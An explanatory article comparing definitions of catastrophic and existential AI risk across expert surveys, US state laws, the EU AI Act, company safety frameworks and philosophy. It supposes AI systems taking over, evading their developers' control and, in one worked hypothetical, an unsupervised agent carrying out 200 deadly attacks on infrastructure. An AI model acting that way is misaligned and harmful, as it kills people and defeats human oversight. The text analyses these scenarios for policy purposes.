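# How catastrophic AI risk is defined, and whether experts mean the same thing by it

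## What a definition of catastrophe has to settle

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence will cause or help cause harm on a very large scale, such as millions of deaths, the collapse of a society, or the end of humanity. Researchers, forecasters, companies and lawmakers discuss it mainly using the terms "catastrophic risk", "existential catastrophe" and "loss of control", along with the informal "p(doom)" (probability of doom). They define these terms differently, and an event large enough to count as a catastrophe in one survey may be hundreds of times too small to count in another.

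Experts' probabilities are hard to compare because two people who give different numbers may disagree about the world or may have different events in mind. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. The two seem to disagree mostly about the world. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to analyze the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI capability will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

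Other gaps between estimates are harder to interpret. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if current practice continues. Forecasting tournaments had produced figures of 0.01% to 0.35% for the same year. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths in the Delphi study, while it meant about 800 million in the tournament that the paper uses for comparison, so one person could believe both sets of numbers. It is unknown how much of the gap the difference in wording explains, because different people answered at different times.

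A person's estimate for one outcome can be reported as an estimate for another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists a 50% estimate from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano among probabilities of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI. In his own 2023 breakdown, Christiano gave 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for the death of most people, none of which is a probability of extinction.

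### Hazard, harm and risk

Risk analysts have long struggled to define "risk". *The Words of Risk Analysis* reproduces the risk researcher Stan Kaplan's recollection that the newly founded Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define the word, and that the committee gave up after four years and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it clearly. The society's current glossary (2018) lists seven definitions. The shortest is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence". A fuller one is uncertainty about, and severity of, an activity's consequences for something that humans value.

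The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk in *Risk management* (2018) as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. ISO wrote this definition for organisations pursuing their own aims. Read literally, it leaves out harm that falls only on outsiders, unless the organisation has made their safety one of its objectives. The society's definition, which refers to what humans value, fits public catastrophes better.

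A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm is the injury or damage itself. Britain's product-safety regulator, OPSS, says that risk depends on the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies the same vocabulary to weapons. The hazard is a model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

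*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates four senses of "risk" that people mix in ordinary speech: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its size. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving bad medical advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, the risk in the last sense is $5,000. This sense works poorly for catastrophes because it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths the same as the certainty of a thousand deaths, although only the first involves a catastrophe.

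Catastrophic risk can be understood as the probability that the harm AI causes within some period, H, reaches the threshold at which harm becomes catastrophic, θ. This is written P(H ≥ θ). Raising θ can never raise this probability, so it is inconsistent to think that at least 800 million deaths are more likely than at least one million over the same period. Lengthening the period can never lower the probability.

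Existential risk adds permanence. Kasirzadeh defines it as the potential for extinction or for an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Chin treats it as a subset of catastrophic risk, which is right only if lost potential counts as harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation that could coexist with survival and material prosperity, an outcome that would score zero on a scale that counts only deaths.

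### Five choices

The Society for Risk Analysis calls disagreement over which values to protect and where to set thresholds "normative ambiguity". Measurement cannot resolve this kind of disagreement. Anyone defining an AI catastrophe has to make at least five choices, and any of them can change whether the same event counts as a catastrophe.

A definition of catastrophe has to specify what kind of harm counts. An AI-driven cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe in the Delphi study, where a loss above $100 billion was enough, but not in a forecasting question about deaths. Definitions with similar numerical thresholds can also measure different harms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly 10% of the world's people, and gives mass unemployment as an example. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022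 also used 10%, but its threshold was 10% of people dead, as Ezra Karger explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

A definition of catastrophe has to set a threshold for the number of deaths. A pandemic that killed 20 million people after terrorists used AI to design the pathogen would exceed the Delphi study's threshold by a factor of twenty and fall short of the tournament's by a factor of forty. It also matters whether the threshold is an absolute number or a share of humanity. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts the Black Death's toll at 200 million, equivalent to four billion deaths today. The Black Death therefore easily passes a threshold of 10% of humanity, but 200 million deaths today would not.

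*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a paper in machine-learning theory, tries to set the line without counting anything. It compares an AI agent's expected performance, A, with two reference points. Baseline value, B, is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Orthogonal value, O, is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, which is usually far worse than B because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves. The degree of catastrophe is (B − A) / (B − O), so a robot that knocks over a vase scores just above 0 and an agent that undoes everything people have built up scores about 1. Earlier theory usually compares an agent with the best possible agent, but an agent can fall short of the best and still do good. Comparison with the worst possible agent doesn't work either, because that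 agent would be malicious and the paper is concerned with indifferent ones.

A is an average over what the designer does not yet know, so the definition applies to a way of building agents, not to an event. A design that nearly always brings enormous benefits but brings ruin one time in a hundred could average above B. Under this definition, its performance would not be catastrophic, but a forecaster would put the risk of catastrophe at 1%.

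A definition of catastrophe has to settle how quickly the harm must occur, whether people can recover from it, and whether it must be a single event. The tournament required the deaths to occur within five years, so a steady decline that killed a tenth of humanity over thirty years would not count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* defines catastrophic risks as those from which people can eventually recover. Sienicki and Sienicki count a collapse as existential only if humanity permanently loses the capacity to restore a viable civilisation, so a collapse from which society could rebuild would not qualify, however many people died. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh argues that smaller AI-driven disruptions could instead weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Someone looking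 for a decisive event might notice only the shock and miss the damage that preceded it.

A definition has to settle how directly AI must cause the catastrophe. Christiano gives a 20% chance that most people die: 11% from an AI takeover and 9% from other routes, such as a more destructive war that follows from building AI. The chance that "AI kills most people" is therefore 11% or 20%, depending on whether a war fought by humans with new weapons counts as caused by AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates only the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power. That estimate, revised in 2022 to more than 10%, excludes plagues engineered by humans.

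A definition has to settle whether "catastrophic risk" means an outcome, a pathway or a capability. If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen but is locked in a laboratory and never misused, someone who means a capability will call the model a catastrophic risk. Someone who means a pathway will ask who could get access to it and what would follow, and someone who means an outcome will say that nothing has happened. Sienicki and Sienicki work with outcomes, and treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints that each need their own evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues sort risks by cause: malicious use, an AI race, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. The Delphi list mixes the types, with "dangerous capabilities" beside "competitive dynamics" and "inequality and unemployment". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI-assisted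 bioweapon could plausibly belong under two of their headings, which is one reason not to add the 24 probabilities together.

### Who uses the terms, and for what

People make these choices to suit their purposes. Machine-learning theorists such as Marklund and colleagues want a quantity they can prove theorems about, so they accept a definition that general readers could not apply. AI safety researchers want to find dangers before they arrive, so Hendrycks and colleagues ask "what could go wrong?" and include mutually incompatible scenarios. This makes sense when searching for dangers but would not work in a forecast.

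Researchers on present harms study discrimination, surveillance, misinformation and lost jobs. Kasirzadeh describes how the field came to classify these as "social" or "ethical" risks, separate from existential risk, because they were seen as more local and recoverable. Some of these researchers object to the ranking this implies, and Koçak and colleagues report their complaint that talk of extinction diverts attention from more imminent harms. These critics think a very high threshold is not neutral, because it affects whose injuries get discussed.

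Forecasters need questions that will eventually be answered "yes" or "no". On the prediction platform Metaculus, the estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Legislators and regulators need a test that an official can apply to a particular company, and some write thresholds of deaths or dollars into law. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI instead lists types of danger: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

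Companies have to decide whether to release a model before anyone knows what it will lead to. They can test what the model is able to do, so their safety frameworks generally assess capabilities, as Chin observes. In effect, the hazard becomes a proxy for the whole chain of harm. Security analysts look for an adversary, and the society's glossary limits security to intentional acts by intelligent actors. Chin avoids the analysts' phrase "threat modeling" because it implies an attacker, and some AI disasters would not involve one.

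### Extension, referent and operationalisation

One way to compare these usages is by extension, the set of events to which a term applies. Every event in the extension of the tournament's "catastrophe" is also in the extension of the Delphi study's, since anything that kills 800 million people also kills a million. But most events that count as catastrophes in the Delphi study don't count as catastrophes in the tournament.

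A referent is what a speaker's term picks out. Two experts share a referent if their terms pick out the same events, even if they would define those terms differently. Experts usually aren't asked for their definitions, and Koçak and colleagues found that speakers in the podcast conversations left about 40% of the definitional steps in their arguments unstated. When the researchers paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, 18% of the pairs were compatible, so one person could have held both. The other 82% did conflict, mostly because of differing forecasts and beliefs about causes. These percentages are rough because the conversations came from a single podcast and language models did the sorting.

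Operationalisation means replacing a broad concept with something that people can observe or count. The tournament's organisers operationalised existential catastrophe as two questions, one about extinction and one about the death of a tenth of humanity. If AI systems permanently took control of a living and prosperous human race, the answer to both would be "no". Carlsmith encouraged others to try more precise versions of the argument's premises, but warned that too much precision can "artificially slim down the relevant scenarios". Saeri and colleagues kept their concept broad, and placed "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" on the same level of their scale as a million deaths. They concede that lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths, and that some experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

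## Thresholds of deaths and dollars in laws and company rules

Scholars put figures on catastrophe before lawmakers did. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the editors Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Milan Ćirković, an astrophysicist, counted a disaster as a global catastrophe if it killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, but not if it killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion, such as a major earthquake. They left the range in between undefined because they saw no need yet for a precise cut-off. Laws need one so that officials can decide whether a company has broken them.

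In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that defined "critical harm" as mass casualties or, for most of the causes it listed, at least $500 million of damage. It did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, whose report led to a second bill, SB 53. A California State Assembly committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it has been in effect since January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing "catastrophic risk" and to follow that plan, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

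### California's definition, part by part

The archive of AI laws that hosts AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the act's wording. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. More than $1 billion of damage to property, or loss of it, is an alternative to the 50 people. Either harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

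- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Every part of this definition removes some events that an ordinary speaker would call catastrophic.

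The act counts deaths and serious injuries together. A gas release that killed nobody but left 51 people with permanent lung damage would meet the threshold, while one that killed 40 people and injured nobody else would not. The act uses the same term for any number of victims above the threshold, whether 51 or five billion.

Under SB 53, property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage. If an AI trading failure wiped $2 trillion off the stock market and did no other damage, the total under the act would be zero. The act's definition of property doesn't mention lost wages or lost output, so the cost of an AI-induced recession probably wouldn't count either.

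The act requires the harm to come from a single incident but doesn't define "incident". Suppose an unsupervised AI agent defrauds 5,000 firms of $1 million each. The total is five times the threshold, but a court could count the fraud as one incident or as 5,000. Slow damage to institutions and trust, which Kasirzadeh regards as a possible route to existential catastrophe, would almost certainly not qualify, because no single incident causes it.

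**The listed conduct** probably excludes more events than any other part of the definition. The cyberattack clause covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used a model to plan and steer an attack on a power grid, supervising the model throughout, the clause would not apply even if 300 people died. A truck bomb designed with a model's help is not a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that sent two trains onto the same track by mistake would not have committed murder or assault. Mass unemployment and election manipulation are not on the list.

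The model must contribute materially to the harm, but it doesn't have to be the only cause, or even a necessary one. If trained microbiologists would have built a pathogen anyway and a model saved them six months, a court could find that the model contributed materially. The act gives no test for how much help is enough. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", so a disaster that nobody could have anticipated falls outside the definition, however many people it killed.

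SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. If the military lawfully used a model to select targets and thousands of civilians died, the deaths would not count. The third is harm from a model combined with other software where the model did not contribute materially. This last exclusion seems redundant, because such harm never met the main definition.

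The main definition also excludes disasters involving smaller models, because it covers only "frontier" models, which are foundation models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The act's whistleblower protections use a second definition of "catastrophic risk", which has the same death and dollar thresholds but covers any foundation model belonging to a frontier developer. An employee could therefore have legal protection for reporting a "catastrophic risk" that the employer's published plan does not have to cover.

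Even specialists summarise the definition in ways that change what it covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* both list help with weapons alongside the death and damage figures, as if any one of them were enough. The statute requires the listed conduct and the harm to occur together. Expert help with a chemical weapon that injured ten people would therefore be a catastrophe on the looser reading but not under the act.

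### New York, Illinois and Congress

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages. It did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Its list of crimes was wider than California's, covering unsupervised conduct by a model that would break any criminal law requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Its test of causation was stricter where a human came between the model and the harm. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the human's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable result of those activities, and the harm had to be one that better design or security could have prevented or reduced.

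The governor signed that version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the earlier text and adopts California's definition almost word for word, including the threshold of 50 people, the single-incident requirement and the rule on share prices. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the amendment in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

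The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same wording. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk begins in 2027 and most other duties begin in 2028. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) gave the property threshold as $1 million, but the bill sets it at $1 billion.

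There is no comprehensive federal law, as Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, confirmed on December 2. The main proposal in the House is the FRONTIER Act, whose full title is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026). It keeps California's 50 people and $1 billion but changes the wording around them in ways that matter:

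- It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons, which could bring in the gang that attacked the power grid.
- It replaces "expert-level" help with help "that is not publicly available". A simple tip would count if nobody could find it elsewhere.
- It places a comma before "arising from a single incident", which makes clear that the phrase limits deaths as well as property damage. In California's text the phrase could, on a strained reading, limit only the damage.

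The bill may change again. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that the bill's sponsors were rewriting it so that stronger state laws would stay in force.

### Europe's definition has no number

The EU AI Act regulates "systemic risk" from general-purpose models. It defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable of these models, can spread at scale through the products and services that use them, and has a "significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act does not state how many deaths or how much financial loss would make an impact significant.

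*Recital 110* of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory passages before the legal articles, lists examples of systemic risk that include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of false or discriminatory content. An AI-driven disinformation campaign that killed nobody could therefore be a systemic risk under the EU law, but it could not be a catastrophic risk under California's. The EU law also differs from California's in setting no minimum severity, because *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm and treats severity as a matter of degree.

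The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other independent experts drafted, gives companies more detail. Companies can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the Act. It names four dangers that every signatory must assess. It also requires each signatory to set its own tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and to justify the level of risk it will accept, so companies rather than the legislature choose the thresholds.

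### Company frameworks

AI companies published severity thresholds before any of these laws took effect. They revise the documents often, so each definition needs a date.

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It counted only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model. This causal test is stricter than California's, and it might exclude the case of the microbiologists who would have succeeded six months later without AI.

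OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. "Economic damage" is broader than California's "property", so lost output could count. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is also plausible, measurable and new, and if its harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

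The frameworks from Google DeepMind and Meta describe harm in words, without general figures for deaths or dollars. DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) covers capabilities that could lead to "severe harm". Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) covers outcomes that would be devastating for humanity on a large scale and perhaps irreversible. Read literally, Meta's wording sets a higher threshold than thousands of deaths, but it lets the company decide where that threshold lies.

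These companies use the description of harm mainly to choose which capabilities to test. SB 53 similarly sets the level of harm at 50 people or $1 billion and leaves each company to decide which capabilities could lead to it. Two companies could therefore accept the same legal definition and still set different warning thresholds for their models.

State law is now moving company rules towards the lower figures. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, and designed it to match the requirements of all three states. A developer may therefore have to assess a risk to 51 people under state law while its own policy uses its strongest language only for a risk to thousands.

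### One event under every definition

Suppose that an unsupervised AI agent built on a frontier model carries out 200 attacks on hospitals, water plants and power stations in Europe and North America over a year, and that experts could have foreseen them. Each attack kills 25 people, seriously injures another ten and destroys $750 million of property, for a total of 5,000 deaths and $150 billion in damage. The table shows how each definition would treat the year as a whole, and includes the two forecasting exercises from the previous section for comparison.

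| Definition | Term | People | Money | Does the year of attacks count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) | Global catastrophe | 10,000 deaths too few; 10 million enough | $10 billion too little; $10 trillion enough | Unclear: too few deaths, and damage in the undefined gap |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Critical harm | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | Yes: it covered a series of cyberattacks |
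| Original RAISE Act (replaced) | Critical harm | 100 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | Yes: no single-incident clause |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Only if the attacks are one incident |
| Amended RAISE Act (from 2027) | Catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California | Only if the attacks are one incident |
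| Illinois act (phased in 2027–2028) | Catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California | Only if the attacks are one incident |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California | Only if the attacks are one incident |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure | Yes |
| Anthropic (2023) | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, on deaths |
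| OpenAI (2025) | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Probably, on deaths |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Severe harm | No general figure | No general figure | Probably, but the company decides |
| Meta (2025) | Catastrophic outcome | No general figure | No general figure | Unclear |
| Delphi study (2026) | Catastrophic harm | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | Yes, on money alone |
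| Forecasting tournament (2022) | Catastrophe | 10% of humanity within five years | None | No |

California has one of the lowest thresholds in the table, but its law might not count a year-long campaign of attacks by one agent, even if the campaign killed 100 times as many people as the threshold. Each attack leaves 35 people dead or seriously injured and costs $750 million, so no single attack passes either test. Whether the campaign counts depends on whether a court treats it as a single incident. There is a good argument that a court should, since the attacks have a common source, but the statute doesn't settle the question.

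Different causes lead to different answers, even when the totals are the same. If the agent instead helped someone release one engineered pathogen, and 5,000 people died of it over the following year, the deaths would clearly come from a single incident and California's definition would apply. If a gang directed all 200 cyberattacks, the event would probably fall outside all three state laws, even if a court treated the attacks as one incident. It would still count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, which doesn't require the AI to act alone.

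An event that meets a definition with a high threshold may still fail one with a lower threshold, because some definitions also limit what can cause the event. A war that killed a tenth of humanity after generals trusted a model's mistaken analysis could satisfy the tournament's definition, but it would fit none of the kinds of conduct that California lists.

The ratio of money to deaths also varies between definitions. Dividing California's $1 billion by its 50 people gives $20 million per victim. The same calculation gives $1 million per death for Bostrom and Ćirković, $100,000 for the Delphi study and very roughly $100 million for OpenAI. Nobody offered these ratios as the value of a life, but they differ by a factor of 1,000, which suggests that the thresholds were not derived from a shared method. The ratios also determine which kind of harm meets a definition first. For example, the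 invented year falls short of the Delphi study's death threshold by a factor of 200 but exceeds its money threshold by $50 billion.

### Why some people want a low line and others a high one

Legislators have good reasons to choose a low threshold. State officials answer for disasters in their own state, and 60 deaths from an AI-assisted chemical attack in Los Angeles would be a political emergency whatever their effect on humanity's future. A threshold of 800 million deaths would also be useless for enforcing a law afterwards, because a prosecutor would be unlikely to bring a case after a disaster that large. Early precautions against small and large disasters also overlap. A company that checks whether its model could help someone infect 51 people has gone some way towards checking whether it could help start a pandemic.

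Legislators may accept a lower threshold when it leads to paperwork instead of a ban, though the texts of the bills don't confirm that anyone reasoned this way. The original RAISE Act, with a threshold of 100 people, prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its penalties reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act lowers the threshold to 50, removes the prohibition and reduces the penalties. California's threshold fell in the same way, from more than 100 victims in an earlier draft of SB 53 that a California State Assembly committee analysed.

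California's threshold is too low for researchers who study extinction. Bridge collapses and ferry accidents regularly kill more than 50 people, and societies recover from them. If these researchers used that threshold, they could learn almost nothing about the risk of extinction from a high probability of "catastrophe", because nearly all of it could come from events with a few hundred victims. Bostrom and Ćirković's examples rule out smaller disasters, such as an earthquake that kills 10,000 people, which is terrible for a country but does not do serious damage across the world. However, hardly any past events reach such a high threshold, so researchers have less evidence and must rely more on argument.

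Very few authors explain why they chose their figures. SB 53 opens with a long list of findings about the benefits and dangers of AI, but none of them justifies 50 people or $1 billion. The later American laws copied the earlier ones, so agreement among the American texts isn't independent support for the numbers. Lawmakers cited by WTOP News valued the copying because a common definition works as a national standard. They estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market.

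The figures may also stay unchanged for longer than other parts of the law. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, partly to account for inflation, but the damage threshold would stay at $1 billion, which smaller disasters would reach as prices rise.

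The FRONTIER Act would give some weight to how far a disaster exceeds the threshold. Independent organisations would assess whether the largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Under that test, a small chance of a billion deaths could count for more than a much larger chance of 51 deaths, even though both are catastrophic risks under the same definition.

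These differences affect what companies can truthfully tell the public. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer announced that "our model poses no catastrophic risk" and meant that it could not kill thousands of people, the statement might be true under the developer's own policy but false under California law. A reader worried about extinction could also take it as reassurance about extinction, which neither definition measures.

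## Existential catastrophe: definitions by extinction, lost value and lost potential

Legal thresholds for catastrophe are measured in victims and dollars, whereas an existential catastrophe is the loss of humanity's future. Philosophers have proposed several definitions since 2002, which differ on what humanity must lose and whether a probable loss is enough.

### From Bostrom to Ord

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the concept by sorting risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm, such as a life sentence in prison for one person or genocide for a people, kills its victims or irreversibly cripples their chance of living the sort of life they want. Existential risks are global and terminal, and their outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating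 intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons falls outside the definition because humanity could eventually recover.

Torres (2015) points out in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that by 2008 Bostrom's grid put existential risks in a wider category of scope, "transgenerational", which includes every generation that could ever exist. *Calamity Theory*, a book of criticism, objects that Bostrom set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and demoted historical violence on a planetary scale (in the chapter *Endgame Philosophy*). Bostrom had written that an endurable risk could still be unacceptable and very serious. The objection is therefore stronger against people who use the category to decide what deserves attention than against the category itself.

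Bostrom divided existential disasters into four kinds:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or on purpose.
- **Crunches:** human life continues but never develops into a far more advanced "posthuman" civilisation. For example, civilisation might collapse and be unable to rebuild because people have already used up the easily mined coal and oil.
- **Shrieks:** an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a sliver of what is possible and desirable, perhaps because a small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values.
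- **Whimpers:** an advanced civilisation drifts, gradually and irrevocably, away from the things people value.

Only a bang has to involve extinction, and a whimper could take a very long time. The concept of existential risk has therefore always included slow decline and outcomes in which humanity survives, although many people now use the term to mean sudden extinction.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revised the definition to require that extinction be "premature" and that the lost potential be potential "for desirable future development". Applying the second phrase requires a view about what is desirable.

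In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), the Oxford philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord describe a case that Bostrom's definition does not settle. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as any other. But Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss, and the loss would not be permanent if humanity escaped. They propose that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability.

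Suppose that humanity's future is worth 100 points before the takeover and nothing if people never escape, and that the chance of escape is 1%. The takeover reduces expected value from 100 points to 1. If the regime later makes escape impossible, expected value falls from 1 to 0, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as another existential catastrophe because it removes most of what was left. Both events are existential catastrophes, even though the first removed 99 times as much expected value as the second. If people escape instead, expected value jumps back up, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an "existential eucatastrophe". They suggest the origin of life as an example.

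In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) returned to the idea of potential, defining existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The book lists three ways to lose it: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. Ord's is probably the best-known short definition, but forecasters later tried and failed to turn it into a resolution criterion. It also doesn't specify a cause. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned AI" within a century at one in ten. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that Ord did not state precisely what "unaligned" meant, so the figure may or may not include AI systems that try to follow instructions and make a catastrophic mistake.

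### Definitions by extinction

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tests several definitions of existential catastrophe by looking for counterexamples. The simplest definition is the extinction of the human species. But humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and its extinction would not seem catastrophic if it had lasted as long as physics allowed. The human species could also disappear without great loss, by evolving into another species or being replaced by other beings with the same capacity for intelligence and feeling.

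Greaves corrects the definition to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". "Earth-originating" includes life that has left Earth, because Earth becoming uninhabitable after people had settled other planets might not end anything of great value. It also excludes unrelated alien civilisations, because their survival would not make the loss any smaller if everyone died.

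The revised definition still leaves out disasters that worry researchers just as much. A nuclear war could reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence level that never regains advanced technology. Climate change could permanently shrink the number of people Earth can support, and a global dictatorship could keep nearly everyone in misery for good. People survive in each case, so Greaves widens the definition to include events about as bad as premature extinction. Because this definition compares other disasters with extinction, it works only for people who think extinction would be enormously bad.

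### Lost value, judged afterwards

The most direct definition based on lost value says that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes humanity's future to lose most of its value. This definition is *ex post*, meaning that whether an event qualifies depends on what actually happens afterward. Greaves defines the value of humanity's future as what would be lost if everyone died immediately and painlessly. Greaves deliberately leaves "most" vague and would accept a threshold of 90% or 50%.

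Under the *ex post* definition, nobody could confirm that an existential catastrophe had occurred while there was still some chance of recovery. Suppose a group uses AI to impose a worldwide dictatorship that looks permanent. If the regime collapsed after ten years, it would not have been an existential catastrophe, even if the people living under it had called it one. Greaves does not think this is a reason to reject the definition, because people can still estimate how likely a takeover is to be permanent and work to prevent it.

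In Greaves's other test case, someone helps a stranger across a road, and the short delay changes which people meet and which children are born. A century later, a descendant of one of those children sets up a permanent dictatorship that would not otherwise have existed. By the *ex post* definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe, because it caused the loss of most of the value of humanity's future.

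Greaves finds this verdict "arguably a little strange" but not obviously wrong. The verdict would not give anyone a reason to stop helping strangers, because refusing is just as likely to have terrible effects that nobody can foresee.

One could avoid this verdict by requiring the harm to be part of the event itself. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was a catastrophe partly because the deaths were part of what people mean by "the tsunami", whereas a dictatorship that results from crossing a road is not part of the crossing. But this requirement would also exclude extinction, because most of what makes extinction so bad is the absence of the centuries that would have followed. One could instead require the harm to be a predictable result of the event. Greaves observes that this comes close to an *ex ante* definition, which judges an event by what people could expect beforehand.

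### Lost value, judged beforehand

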